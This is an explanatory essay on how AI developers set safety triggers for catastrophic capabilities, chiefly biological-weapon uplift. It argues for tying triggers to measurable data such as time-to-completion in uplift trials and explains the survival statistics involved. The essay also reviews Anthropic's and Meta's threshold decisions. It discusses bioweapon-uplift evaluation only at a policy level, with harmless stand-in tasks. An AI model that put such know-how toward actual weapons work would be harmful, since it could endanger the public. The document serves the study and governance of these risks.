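# Tying AI safety triggers to data a lab can collect rather than to proven outcomes

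## What is a safety trigger, and what can it be tied to?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks that set out which severe dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The usual dangers are help with chemical and biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up the building of further AI systems. The central part of a framework is the trigger, a condition stated in advance that obliges the developer to take a protective measure. The measure might be a filter on certain requests, a limit on who may use the model, or tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere.

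A lab states the condition in advance to bind a later decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without predefined thresholds such decisions tend to become ad hoc. A company with a finished model and a launch date has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favorably.

### The if-then commitment

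Most triggers are part of what Holden Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development if it needs time to add them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and set it out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

His worked example is a model that acts as an expert adviser on weapons. Capability X, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Safeguard Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and to store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.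 The weights must be secured because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

If-then commitments are appealing partly for a political reason: people who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same text. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive can expect to pay for little more than some testing. They still need to agree on what would show that the capability had arrived, and the if-then form does not settle that by itself.

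The frameworks have not settled it either. The first version of the policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a plain if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic has since loosened both halves. On the "then" side, it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. On the "if" side, it stopped using prespecified tests in October 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests change often. It asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot yet give "highly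 specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. An outsider can therefore look up which capability would call for stronger safeguards, but not which test results would show that a model has it.

### Thresholds by capability and by outcome

A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which a safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers use this kind of threshold more than any other, and gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer first lists the outcomes it regards as intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause them, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

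The Forum also describes thresholds set on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and thresholds set directly on risk, meaning the estimated probability and size of a harm. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long flight records and the ways aircraft fail are well understood. AI developers have no comparable record, so risk thresholds, though the most direct kind, are currently the hardest to apply.

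In practice, capability and outcome are hard to separate. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) label CB-1 and CB-2, count as capability thresholds but are defined mostly by outcomes. Under Anthropic's policy, CB-1 covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

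Anthropic spells CB-2 out further. A well-resourced team could, with the model, get all the way from the design of an agent to its dissemination, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes fix some of the terms:

- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The "small number" of specialists is in the hundreds.
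- The harm is comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse.
- "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

Both definitions describe what somebody could accomplish with the model's help, and CB-2 adds a comparison with what the same team could have accomplished without it. They are in effect claims about uplift, the improvement a model makes to what a person can do. They include no test score, and no factor or percentage to define "significantly". The wording also varies slightly between documents. Writing about its later model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described CB-1 as meaningful help in synthesising a known weapon for someone with a basic technical background, which leaves out deployment, one of the harder parts.

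These words determine which protections Anthropic promises. For CB-1, it promises to maintain or improve a set of protections that includes classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), access controls for trusted users and security for the model's weights. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. The words can be hard to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 places Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

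### The tests a developer can run

Evidence about a threshold comes from evaluations. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that a computer can administer and usually score. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand. Karnofsky's primer uses the term for teams that try to break a model's safeguards and approve the safeguards only if those attempts fail, but developers also ask biologists or security researchers to judge how much a model's unrestricted answers would help an attacker. In an uplift trial, some participants get the model, others get only tools such as a search engine, and researchers compare how well the two groups do the same work.

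The Carnegie Endowment primer derives these tests from an experiment that nobody can run, because it would mean releasing a weapon. Determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no deep expertise would be given basic equipment and the model, and told to produce and release a particular weapon. Researchers would then see whether they succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform a control group without the model. Karnofsky uses this experiment as the starting point for more feasible tests. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the process but involve a harmless organism. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model, answering one group's questions over chat while a control group works without help. This study wouldn't measure an existing model, but it would show which steps people find hardest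 and when advice makes a difference, and its transcripts could supply questions for quicker automated tests. The simplest tests are question sets, which made up most of what developers ran in 2024.

If any good adviser on weapons could answer a set of biology questions, a model that fails them is not a good adviser, but a model that passes may or may not be one. Karnofsky (2024) therefore argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that easy tests like this are reassuring while models are weak, but once models pass them, the results are neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. He proposes that each tripwire have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. In his example, the test is whether a model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction.

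All these tests also depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. A model that looks harmless under one set of prompts may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has memorised material close to the test.

### How far each measure stands from the harm

A trigger can be tied to any of these results, or to something even further from the harm. The table lists the candidates in order, from the most distant to the harm itself.

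| What the trigger refers to | What it records | What a lab needs in order to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How much calculation went into the model | Its own records, or a plan of the training run |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts held-out text (lower is better) | One automated run over a stored text |
| Benchmark score | How many set questions the model answers correctly | Specialists to write the questions, and care to keep them out of training data |
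| Performance on a realistic task | Whether the model can do work that resembles one step of the threat | A harmless stand-in for the step, suitable tools, and often experts to grade the result |
| Uplift to people | How much better people do with the model than without it | Participants, a control group, supervision, sometimes a laboratory, and a good deal of calendar time |
| Real harm | Whether someone caused the outcome with the model's help | An actual attack, which no lab may stage and which comes too late to act on |

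The order is approximate, and a careless uplift trial could easily be less useful than a well-built realistic task. But in general, the closer a measure is to the harm, the harder it is to collect. The difficulty rises most when a test needs human participants, because a lab can repeat an automated test overnight on every new model but can't do the same with volunteers. An outside group, MCNAIR, reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 and singled out the decision's dependence on human-intensive evaluations.

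Training compute and general perplexity are easy to collect, but they aren't tied to any particular danger. A lab would get the same numbers whether it was worried about pathogens or bank fraud. The Frontier Model Forum accepts compute only as a first filter, because a compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities and catch a large one without any. A virology benchmark is more specific, though a high score doesn't show whether a person at a laboratory bench could use the answers. An uplift trial on one step of the work measures this directly, but only for that step.

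Those other steps matter a great deal in biology. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that building a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence, and seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of completing the chain. Making one of those steps certain to succeed only doubles the overall chance, to less than 2%. Help can matter much more if most of the difficulty is in one step. If, purely for illustration, six steps each have a 90% chance of success and the seventh has a 2% chance, the whole chain succeeds about 1% of the time. Raising the seventh step alone to 50% raises the overall chance to about 27%. A step like the seventh is a bottleneck, one that stops most people who attempt the whole process, and a measurement there is more useful than the same measurement at any other step.

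### Triggers that a lab can measure

A June 2026 proposal builds on this with the principle that triggers for protective measures should be tied to data a lab can collect. Its two examples are time-to-completion in uplift trials and the degree of human correction required. The first is how long a participant takes to finish a defined task to a defined standard. The second is how often and how heavily people must repair the model's work before it is usable. Both fall in the part of the table just short of real harm, where evidence is expensive but a lab can still obtain it lawfully, ethically and in time to act.

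The proposal keeps thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adds warning levels, which are intermediate triggers that a model would reach earlier and that have their own protective measures. Each warning level would concern a bottleneck in the process of making a weapon, and knowledge might be treated separately from hands-on execution. The lab would commit in advance to the margin that counts, so a partial result could require it to act even if no one had shown that the model can help a person all the way to a finished weapon.

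Parts of this idea have precedents. Karnofsky's primer already allowed for a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that a tripwire is near. Karnofsky also held that once a model does well on a limit eval, a developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the dangerous capability is present and act accordingly, which makes the test result the practical trigger. Even Anthropic allows, in its policy on automated AI research, that it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The June 2026 proposal goes further by requiring intermediate triggers to be based on data a lab can collect. It does not set the trigger levels, which its author disclaims the expertise to define, and it leaves open which steps to measure, how large a reduction in time or correction should count, and what a lab would then have to do.

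## Why not wait for proof that a model can cause the harm?

Instead of using a measurable trigger, a lab could wait to act until someone has shown that a model would enable the harm. Meta has organised its safety framework around outcomes, for good reasons.

### The case for naming the outcome

Meta (2025) made the argument in version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which put a model in its highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's "threat scenarios". Meta considered only catastrophic outcomes that existing tools did not already make possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.

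An outcome-based trigger is based on the harm people want to prevent. Hardly anyone objects to a model knowing virology, since designing vaccines requires much of the same knowledge as designing a weapon. Meta argued that starting from outcomes kept it from "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it had some capability, and so from holding back harmless and useful models. The Frontier Model Forum likewise sees outcome-based thresholds as a way to deal with capabilities that have both good and bad uses, and as a possible link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) includes them among the options for biology.

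Thresholds based on outcomes also stay useful longer than those based on test scores. Suppose a lab had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a particular virology test. A few model generations later, every new model might pass, and the trigger would no longer distinguish between them. An outcome such as a novel weapon made without a world-leading specialist does not go out of date in this way. Meta called its outcome-based thresholds "precise and somewhat durable". The qualifier "somewhat" seems right, because a lab still needs tests to decide whether a model meets the threshold, and those tests do go out of date.

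Meta has since moved away from the strictest version of the idea. In April 2026 it replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework is still based on outcomes, but a model now counts as "high" risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. Only the next category up, "critical", still uses the phrase "uniquely enable".

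Version 1.1 also had a middle category for models that gave significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. Meta promised not to release such a model until it had reduced the risk, but conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, so senior managers would make the final assessment. The new framework has no such number for biology either. In one of its scenarios, a group with extensive resources could "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a novel agent. A lab can measure acceleration, at least on a harmless task, but Meta does not say how much would be meaningful.

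### No lab can run the experiment

Direct proof would require the experiment that Karnofsky imagined, in which people try to make a weapon and release it. No lab could do this ethically. The Biological Weapons Convention also forbids its member states to develop such weapons and requires them to prohibit the work within their borders. Developers therefore test pieces of the process, mostly on paper or with harmless substitutes, and infer the rest.

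The inference is weakest for new agents. When a model describes how to make something already in the literature, an expert can check the answer against published work. A new design has no published work to check it against, so experts can say whether it looks sound, but only an experiment would show whether it works. Anthropic admits in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that it could not test experimentally whether the biological designs the model produced in pre-launch tests would work as intended. Reviewers can rate a design highly that would fail in the lab, or mark down an odd one that would have worked.

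CB-2 and Meta's "uniquely enable" test are both comparative, so even a finished weapon built with a model's help would not prove that the model meets either one. Researchers would also need a similar team to make the same attempt without the model and fail.

Some experiments are feasible but slow. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that announced Anthropic's rewritten policy, mentions an extensive trial of hands-on laboratory work that the company supported. Anthropic found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would therefore have applied to an outdated model.

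### The asymmetry argument

If proof were merely hard to get, a lab might expect to err equally often in both directions. The June 2026 proposal, the one that would tie triggers to data a lab can collect, holds that the errors lean one way. Its argument can be set out as follows:

1. A model is over an outcome-based threshold only if people could, with its help, complete every step on the way to the harm.
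2. A lab can gather only partial, indirect evidence about each step and can never observe the whole.
3. To conclude "crossed", the lab needs convincing evidence about all the steps together.
4. To conclude "not crossed", it needs only one step that is missing or in doubt.
5. When there are many steps and imperfect tests, some step will nearly always be in doubt.
6. So the lab will tend to conclude "not crossed", even for some models that are in fact over the threshold.

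Even a lab acting in good faith can end its inquiry after one negative result but respond to a positive result by looking for another negative. Meta's 2025 framework made this part of its procedure. If a model did not uniquely enable an essential part of the pathway to a harmful outcome, Meta reasoned, the company would know that nobody could use the model to cause that outcome, because that part was "still a barrier". If the model did uniquely enable it, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and run its assessments again.

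Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a process has six steps, and the assessors are 80% confident that each one is achievable with the model's help. If the six judgements are independent, their confidence that all six are achievable is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26%. They think every step is probably within reach, yet they also think, correctly, that the whole is probably out of reach. To believe that the model was more likely than not over the threshold, they would need about 89% confidence in every step. To be 90% sure, they would need about 98%. (These percentages describe how sure the assessors are that a step can be done. In the earlier seven-step illustration, the percentages were the chances that an actual attempt would succeed.)

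The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. Doubts about different steps often have a common source, such as whether the model's advice is reliable in general. Suppose the assessors think there is a three-in-four chance that the model is a sound adviser, which would make each step 95% likely to be achievable, and a one-in-four chance that it is a poor one, which would make each step only 35% likely. Their confidence in any single step is still 80%, but their confidence in all six rises from 26% to about 55%, which changes the verdict. If the steps were either all achievable or all unachievable, the figure would be 80%. It can also fall below 26%, when a choice that makes one step easier makes another harder. The six separate judgements are compatible with any overall figure from zero to 80%, so a lab that only grades steps one at a time is missing much of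 what it needs to judge the whole.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the fact that the steps form a chain. If one step is beyond everyone involved, nobody makes the weapon, and a lab that reports this is not biased. But the lab is wrong to assume that nobody could do a step just because nobody could test it. A lab can also make the mistake of counting only the model's abilities. CB-2 is about a well-resourced team, which can do some of the work without any model. If the team can do three of the six steps unaided, only three depend on the model, and assessors who are 80% confident in each of those are about 51% confident in the whole chain. A gap in the model's knowledge counts against a verdict of "crossed" only if the team has the same gap.

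Someone could also accept the 26% and still object to what a lab does with it. "Probably not crossed" accurately describes a 26% chance. But the harm in Anthropic's definition is comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and few people would ignore a one-in-four chance that a product could help a team cause that.

### What Anthropic decided about Mythos 5

Anthropic faced such a decision in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model it had trained. The company planned to offer Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to everyone else. In the system card, Anthropic set out the evidence on both sides of the CB-2 question.

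The strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant disease, in which general biologists working with the model did better overall than teams with specialists in the field. Mythos 5 also led the other models on a prediction task involving a virus that does not cause disease and that gene therapists use to deliver DNA, and it stayed accurate when given potentially misleading training data that made earlier models worse. Experts who probed the model by hand called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several reported independently that it had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

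Anthropic considered two weaknesses the most disqualifying. The first was in open-ended ideas and design. The model was good at recombining and extending published knowledge, but it rarely produced an approach that reviewers thought genuinely new, and it preferred over-engineered designs to simpler ones. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell its promising ideas from speculation. The second was poor strategic judgement. The model tended to accept the user's framing, and it went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws in them. Its timelines were too optimistic, and it missed how errors compound over a long programme.

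The company gave two more general reasons for discounting its impressive results. In its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. Getting the best scientific work out of a model also still takes a user who is highly skilled in both science and using language models, and performance drops quickly when the user steers it badly.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it described the model as "near the border". It thought the model could likely speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also thought that substituting the model for world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas".

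Anthropic then added protections that the verdict did not require. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers that restrict access to frontier research capabilities in biology. When they detect such a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Vetted users with beneficial projects can apply for full access through a separate programme. Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in the classifiers so it could launch sooner, which presumably means that some legitimate biologists get the weaker model. The company thought that a highly sophisticated state could still have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted model if it made a determined effort, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model.

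This record supports the asymmetry argument only in part. The two weaknesses Anthropic called disqualifying affect the whole process, not just one doubtful step. Both also concern qualities that a world-leading specialist is valued for, so they bear directly on whether the model could replace one. A fair-minded assessor could agree with the verdict on the same evidence.

The argument applies better to the missing laboratory evidence. Anthropic lists its inability to validate the designs as one of the model's limitations, and says it compounds the other two. But this is a limit on what Anthropic knows, and it would be the same if every design worked. Counting it as a reason for "not crossed" means treating the ban on testing as evidence of safety.

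The proposal's author also points out that no trigger required the new classifiers. Anthropic chose to add them, and its CB-2 commitment allowed it to narrow them without finding that the danger had fallen. If Anthropic's judgement is good, the public loses little. But a different company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, could have published the same verdict and added no classifiers.

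### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had already acted without proof under its earlier policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4, even though it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. ASL-3 was the stricter of the two levels the policy had defined in detail, and it was mainly meant to keep chemical and biological weapons from people with fairly modest resources and expertise.

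When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it generalised from this experience, saying that preset capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, and the results are no longer strong evidence either way, as Karnofsky had warned about easy tests.

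Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but the ambiguity was a bigger problem outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, and it reports that its own uncertainty made a "weak external case" for that. A developer can act on a suspicion, but it can hardly expect its competitors to accept the burden of new safeguards for the same reason.

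### Treating doubt as a yes

Anthropic's conduct in 2025 suggests a reply to the asymmetry argument. A lab can keep its outcome-based threshold but treat a model as having crossed it unless the lab can rule that out. Doubt about one step is then no longer enough to avoid the safeguards, because the lab has to show that the model is safe.

Meta did not wait for proof, even though its framework is based on outcomes. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, covers the first model in Meta's Muse family. Before adding safeguards, Meta was "unable to rule out" that a public release could materially contribute to its chemical and biological threat scenarios. It therefore rated the unprotected model high risk, although nobody had shown that the model could help anyone complete a scenario. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to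 detect persistent misuse and monitor possible attackers over longer periods. After testing these measures, it judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model.

Meta's current framework uses its first round of tests to establish the absence of risk. A model that does well on them moves on to more realistic tests. For cyberattacks, a model that solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each, is provisionally rated high risk, and Meta will not deploy it in that setting until the harder tests are finished. The 75% score is a trigger based on data a lab can collect, and Meta uses it to help apply a threshold defined by outcomes.

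Anthropic applies the same default to CB-1. In the Mythos 5 system card, it says it would classify the model as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It kept to this default even though the model fell short of the scores Anthropic had set for some of the automated tests. The stronger form of the asymmetry argument holds that a threshold defined by outcomes must lean towards "not crossed". These cases refute it, because they show that the lean comes from the default, which a lab can choose.

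But Anthropic did not use the CB-1 default for CB-2, the more dangerous capability. The same system card therefore has one standard of proof for known weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2, which means it had not ruled out that the model was over it. Under the CB-1 default, Mythos 5 would have counted as CB-2.

Anthropic's next decisions followed the same pattern. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. That decision did little to test the standard, because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Mythos 5.1, in September, was a better test. Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The judgement rested mostly on weaknesses that MCNAIR found in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas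 and well-calibrated technical guidance. Much the same weaknesses decided the Mythos 5 case.

There are reasonable arguments against extending the default to CB-2. After a false alarm, classifiers that cover frontier biology would hinder researchers who would use the model to develop treatments. A company that announces a crossing on thin evidence may also find that fewer people believe its next announcement. The June 2026 proposal acknowledges this and does not call for labs to declare thresholds crossed on weak evidence.

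The standard is also vague, because "cannot rule out" has no definite meaning until a lab says how small a chance it will ignore. The six-step example shows how much depends on that choice.

| Rule for the verdict | Confidence needed in each of six independent steps for "crossed" |
|---|---|
| Crossed only if at least 90% likely | About 98% |
| Crossed if more likely than not | About 89% |
| Crossed unless the chance is below 5% | About 61% |
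| Crossed unless the chance is below 1% | About 46% |

Assessors who are 80% confident about every step would answer "not crossed" under either of the rules that demand positive proof, and "crossed" under either of the rules that demand proof of safety. Their system card could contain the same tests and expert opinions in both cases. A lab that leaves the rule unstated can choose it after seeing the results, which a trigger is supposed to prevent.

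Once a lab applies the default, it rarely gets a chance to lift it. Quick tests no longer reassure anyone, slow tests finish after the next model has appeared, and each new model is usually at least as capable as the last. Anthropic has treated many successive models as CB-1. That may well be right, but a trigger that fires for every new model, like a saturated benchmark, cannot distinguish a model that saves a weapons team a few days from one that saves it a year. To do that, a lab has to measure how much time the model saves.

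## How does time-to-completion work as a measure?

A lab can measure how much time a model saves by running an uplift trial and timing both groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial of this type that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The main outcome was whether people finished, but the researchers also recorded when they finished, so the trial shows what a time-based trigger would involve.

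### Setting up the trial

The lab first chooses a harmless stand-in task that requires the same skills as the step it is worried about. In the 2025 trial, participants grew a standard line of human cells, assembled DNA from supplied pieces, and produced a virus that does not cause disease. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. These checks make a stand-in more credible, but researchers can only check it against tasks they are allowed to run.

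The lab then sets the standard for "finished", ideally one that an instrument can check. To pass the cell-growing task, participants had to regrow their cells three times in a row, with at least 70% alive after the first round and at least 85% after each of the other two. The choice of endpoint can determine whether an effect appears. In the DNA task, people with the models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the two groups made correct requests at similar rates. The models would therefore have appeared to save time if the clock had stopped at the first request, but little or none if it had stopped at the first correct one.

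Settling the standard before the trial starts is safest, though hard to do perfectly. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance but lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the study ended, because they had supplied participants with only small amounts of DNA. They made the change before they learned who had used the models, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that researchers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. A lab with a binding trigger therefore needs a rule for such changes, and it would be reasonable to allow them only before unblinding.

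Next, the lab assigns people to groups at random, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. In the 2025 trial, an independent statistician did this with a public source of random numbers. The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post. The researchers blocked all AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who graded their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed them before grading.

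Time-to-completion runs from when participants may begin a task until their work passes or they reach the deadline, which in this trial came after 39 four-hour sessions. Participants could work on several tasks at once, so the days they took to finish one task included time spent on others. Hong and colleagues therefore treat these times as a rough measure of overall efficiency. A lab could measure the time for each task more accurately by giving participants one task at a time.

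Waiting also complicates the measure in biology, because a model's advice doesn't make cells grow faster. Suppose a task takes 30 days, 20 of them spent waiting, and a model halves the other ten days of work. The total falls to 25 days, a ratio of only 1.2, while the ratio for the work alone is 2. Anyone setting a trigger therefore has to specify whether it counts calendar days or hours of work.

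### People who never finish

Some people are still working when the deadline arrives, so the lab knows only that they needed longer than the time allowed. Statisticians call this a censored observation. The following data are invented, with nine people in each group and a deadline of 40 days.

| Group | Days taken by those who finished (invented) | Still unfinished at day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 | 4 people |
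| Model and internet | 8, 11, 13, 14, 15, 32, 36, 39 | 1 person |

Eight of the nine people in the model group finished, against five of nine in the internet group. But if the lab averages only the finishers' times, the model group took 21 days and the internet group took 20, so the model seems to have slowed people down. This is misleading because more slow workers finished in the model group, which raised its average, while the internet group's slow workers missed the deadline and were left out. The more a model helps people who would otherwise fail, the larger this error can become.

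The lab could instead enter 40 days for everyone who did not finish. This is better, but it understates the true average because those people would have needed more than 40 days and some might never have succeeded. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* notes that the ordinary mean cannot be estimated when observations are censored.

The median avoids the problem as long as at least half of each group finishes. With nine people, the median is the fifth person's finishing time, however long the rest take. In the invented data, the fifth person finished on day 30 in the internet group and on day 15 in the model group. The ratio of medians is 2, so the typical person finished twice as fast with the model.

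The usual way to account for people who quit partway is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which tracks the share of people who have not yet finished. Each time someone finishes, the curve falls by a proportion that depends on how many people were still working at that moment. Someone who quits on day 12 counts as still working until then, but not afterwards. This is fair only if the people who quit would have done about as well as those who stayed. If weaker participants in one group quit more often, that group would look faster than it really was. In the 2025 trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as failures when comparing success rates, which prevents this bias but may be too harsh on people who left for unrelated reasons.

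### Three summaries a trigger could use

The ratio of medians is the easiest summary to explain to people outside the lab. But it cannot be calculated if fewer than half of either group finishes, which is common on hard tasks. Hong and colleagues could report medians for only two of their five tasks.

The hazard ratio avoids that limitation. A hazard is the rate at which people who are still working finish at a given moment, and the hazard ratio is the model group's rate divided by the internet group's. A ratio above one means that the model group finishes faster. (In medical trials, where the name comes from, the event is often a death, so a ratio below one is good.) A simple estimate of each group's hazard is its number of completions divided by the total days its members spent on the task. In the invented data, the model group had 8 completions in 208 person-days and the internet group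 had 5 in 260, which again gives a ratio of 2. The two summaries should agree when each group finishes at a steady rate, because doubling a steady rate halves the median time.

Real completion rates may not be steady. Royston and Parmar (2013) argue in *Restricted mean survival time* that a single hazard ratio is misleading when the ratio changes during a trial, because the estimate then depends on how long the researchers follow participants. In the invented data, the ratio is about 2.7 up to day 15 and about 1.5 afterwards, so a lab that stopped on day 15 would report a much larger effect than one that waited until day 40. The ratio could easily fall in a similar way if a model helped people more with planning than with lab work.

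Royston and Parmar propose the difference in restricted mean time instead. The restricted mean is the average time up to a fixed horizon, counting anyone still working at the horizon as having taken that long. It equals the area, up to the horizon, under the curve showing the share of people who have not yet finished. With a horizon of 40 days, the restricted means in the invented data are 28.9 days for the internet group and 23.1 for the model group, so the model saved 5.8 days on average within that period. The calculation is the same as entering 40 days for everyone who didn't finish, but the result is no longer presented as the average time to completion. This measure doesn't require assuming steady rates, and its result is in days. But it depends on the horizon, so two labs can compare results only if they used the same one.

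These summaries can make the same trial look quite different. In the 2025 cell-growing task, the medians were about 14 days apart, while the restricted means over 53 days were about six days apart. On the pipetting task, a standard test of finishing rates found a statistically significant advantage for the model group, but the difference in restricted means was not significant. Most people passed that task within a few days, so the restricted mean probably depended mainly on the minority who took weeks or never passed. A lab that had promised to act on "a significant reduction in time" could have justified either acting or not acting, so a lab has to name both the task and the summary in advance.

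If nobody in the internet group finishes, no ratio between the groups is usable. Vaccaro and colleagues define an uplift ratio as performance with the model divided by performance without it, and they treat an infinite value as a sign that the model made something newly possible. This seems right in principle, but in a small trial one lucky success in the model group would make the ratio infinite.

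### How many people have to finish

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of completions. The invented trial has 13, and the 95% confidence interval for its hazard ratio runs from about 0.65 to about 6. The trial therefore cannot show whether the model doubles people's speed or has no effect.

Trial designers commonly use Schoenfeld's formula, which *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* sets out for medical trials. For two groups of equal size it is:

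completions needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio the lab wants to be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the model makes no difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of that size, at 80%. Detecting a doubled rate takes about 66 completions in the two groups together (31.36 divided by 0.480), and detecting a rate 1.5 times as high takes about 191. As a check, Royston and Parmar report that a trial needs about 510 events to detect a 25% lower rate with 90% power, and the formula gives 508.

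The lab calculates the number of participants by dividing the number of completions by the share of people it expects to finish. The table shows this calculation for a whole process that 6% of people finish and a single step that 60% finish. Those shares are close to what the 2025 trial found for its core sequence and for cell growing.

| Finishing rate with the model, relative to without | Completions needed | Participants if 6% finish | Participants if 60% finish |
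|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 630 | 10,500 | 1,050 |
| 1.5 times | 191 | about 3,200 | about 320 |
| 2 times | 66 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 3 times | 26 | about 430 | about 45 |

Detecting a doubled rate over the whole process would take about seven times as many people as the 2025 trial enrolled. Detecting it on the single step would take fewer people than that trial had. This favors measuring bottlenecks, because a lab can recruit, supervise and pay enough people to get a clear answer about one step.

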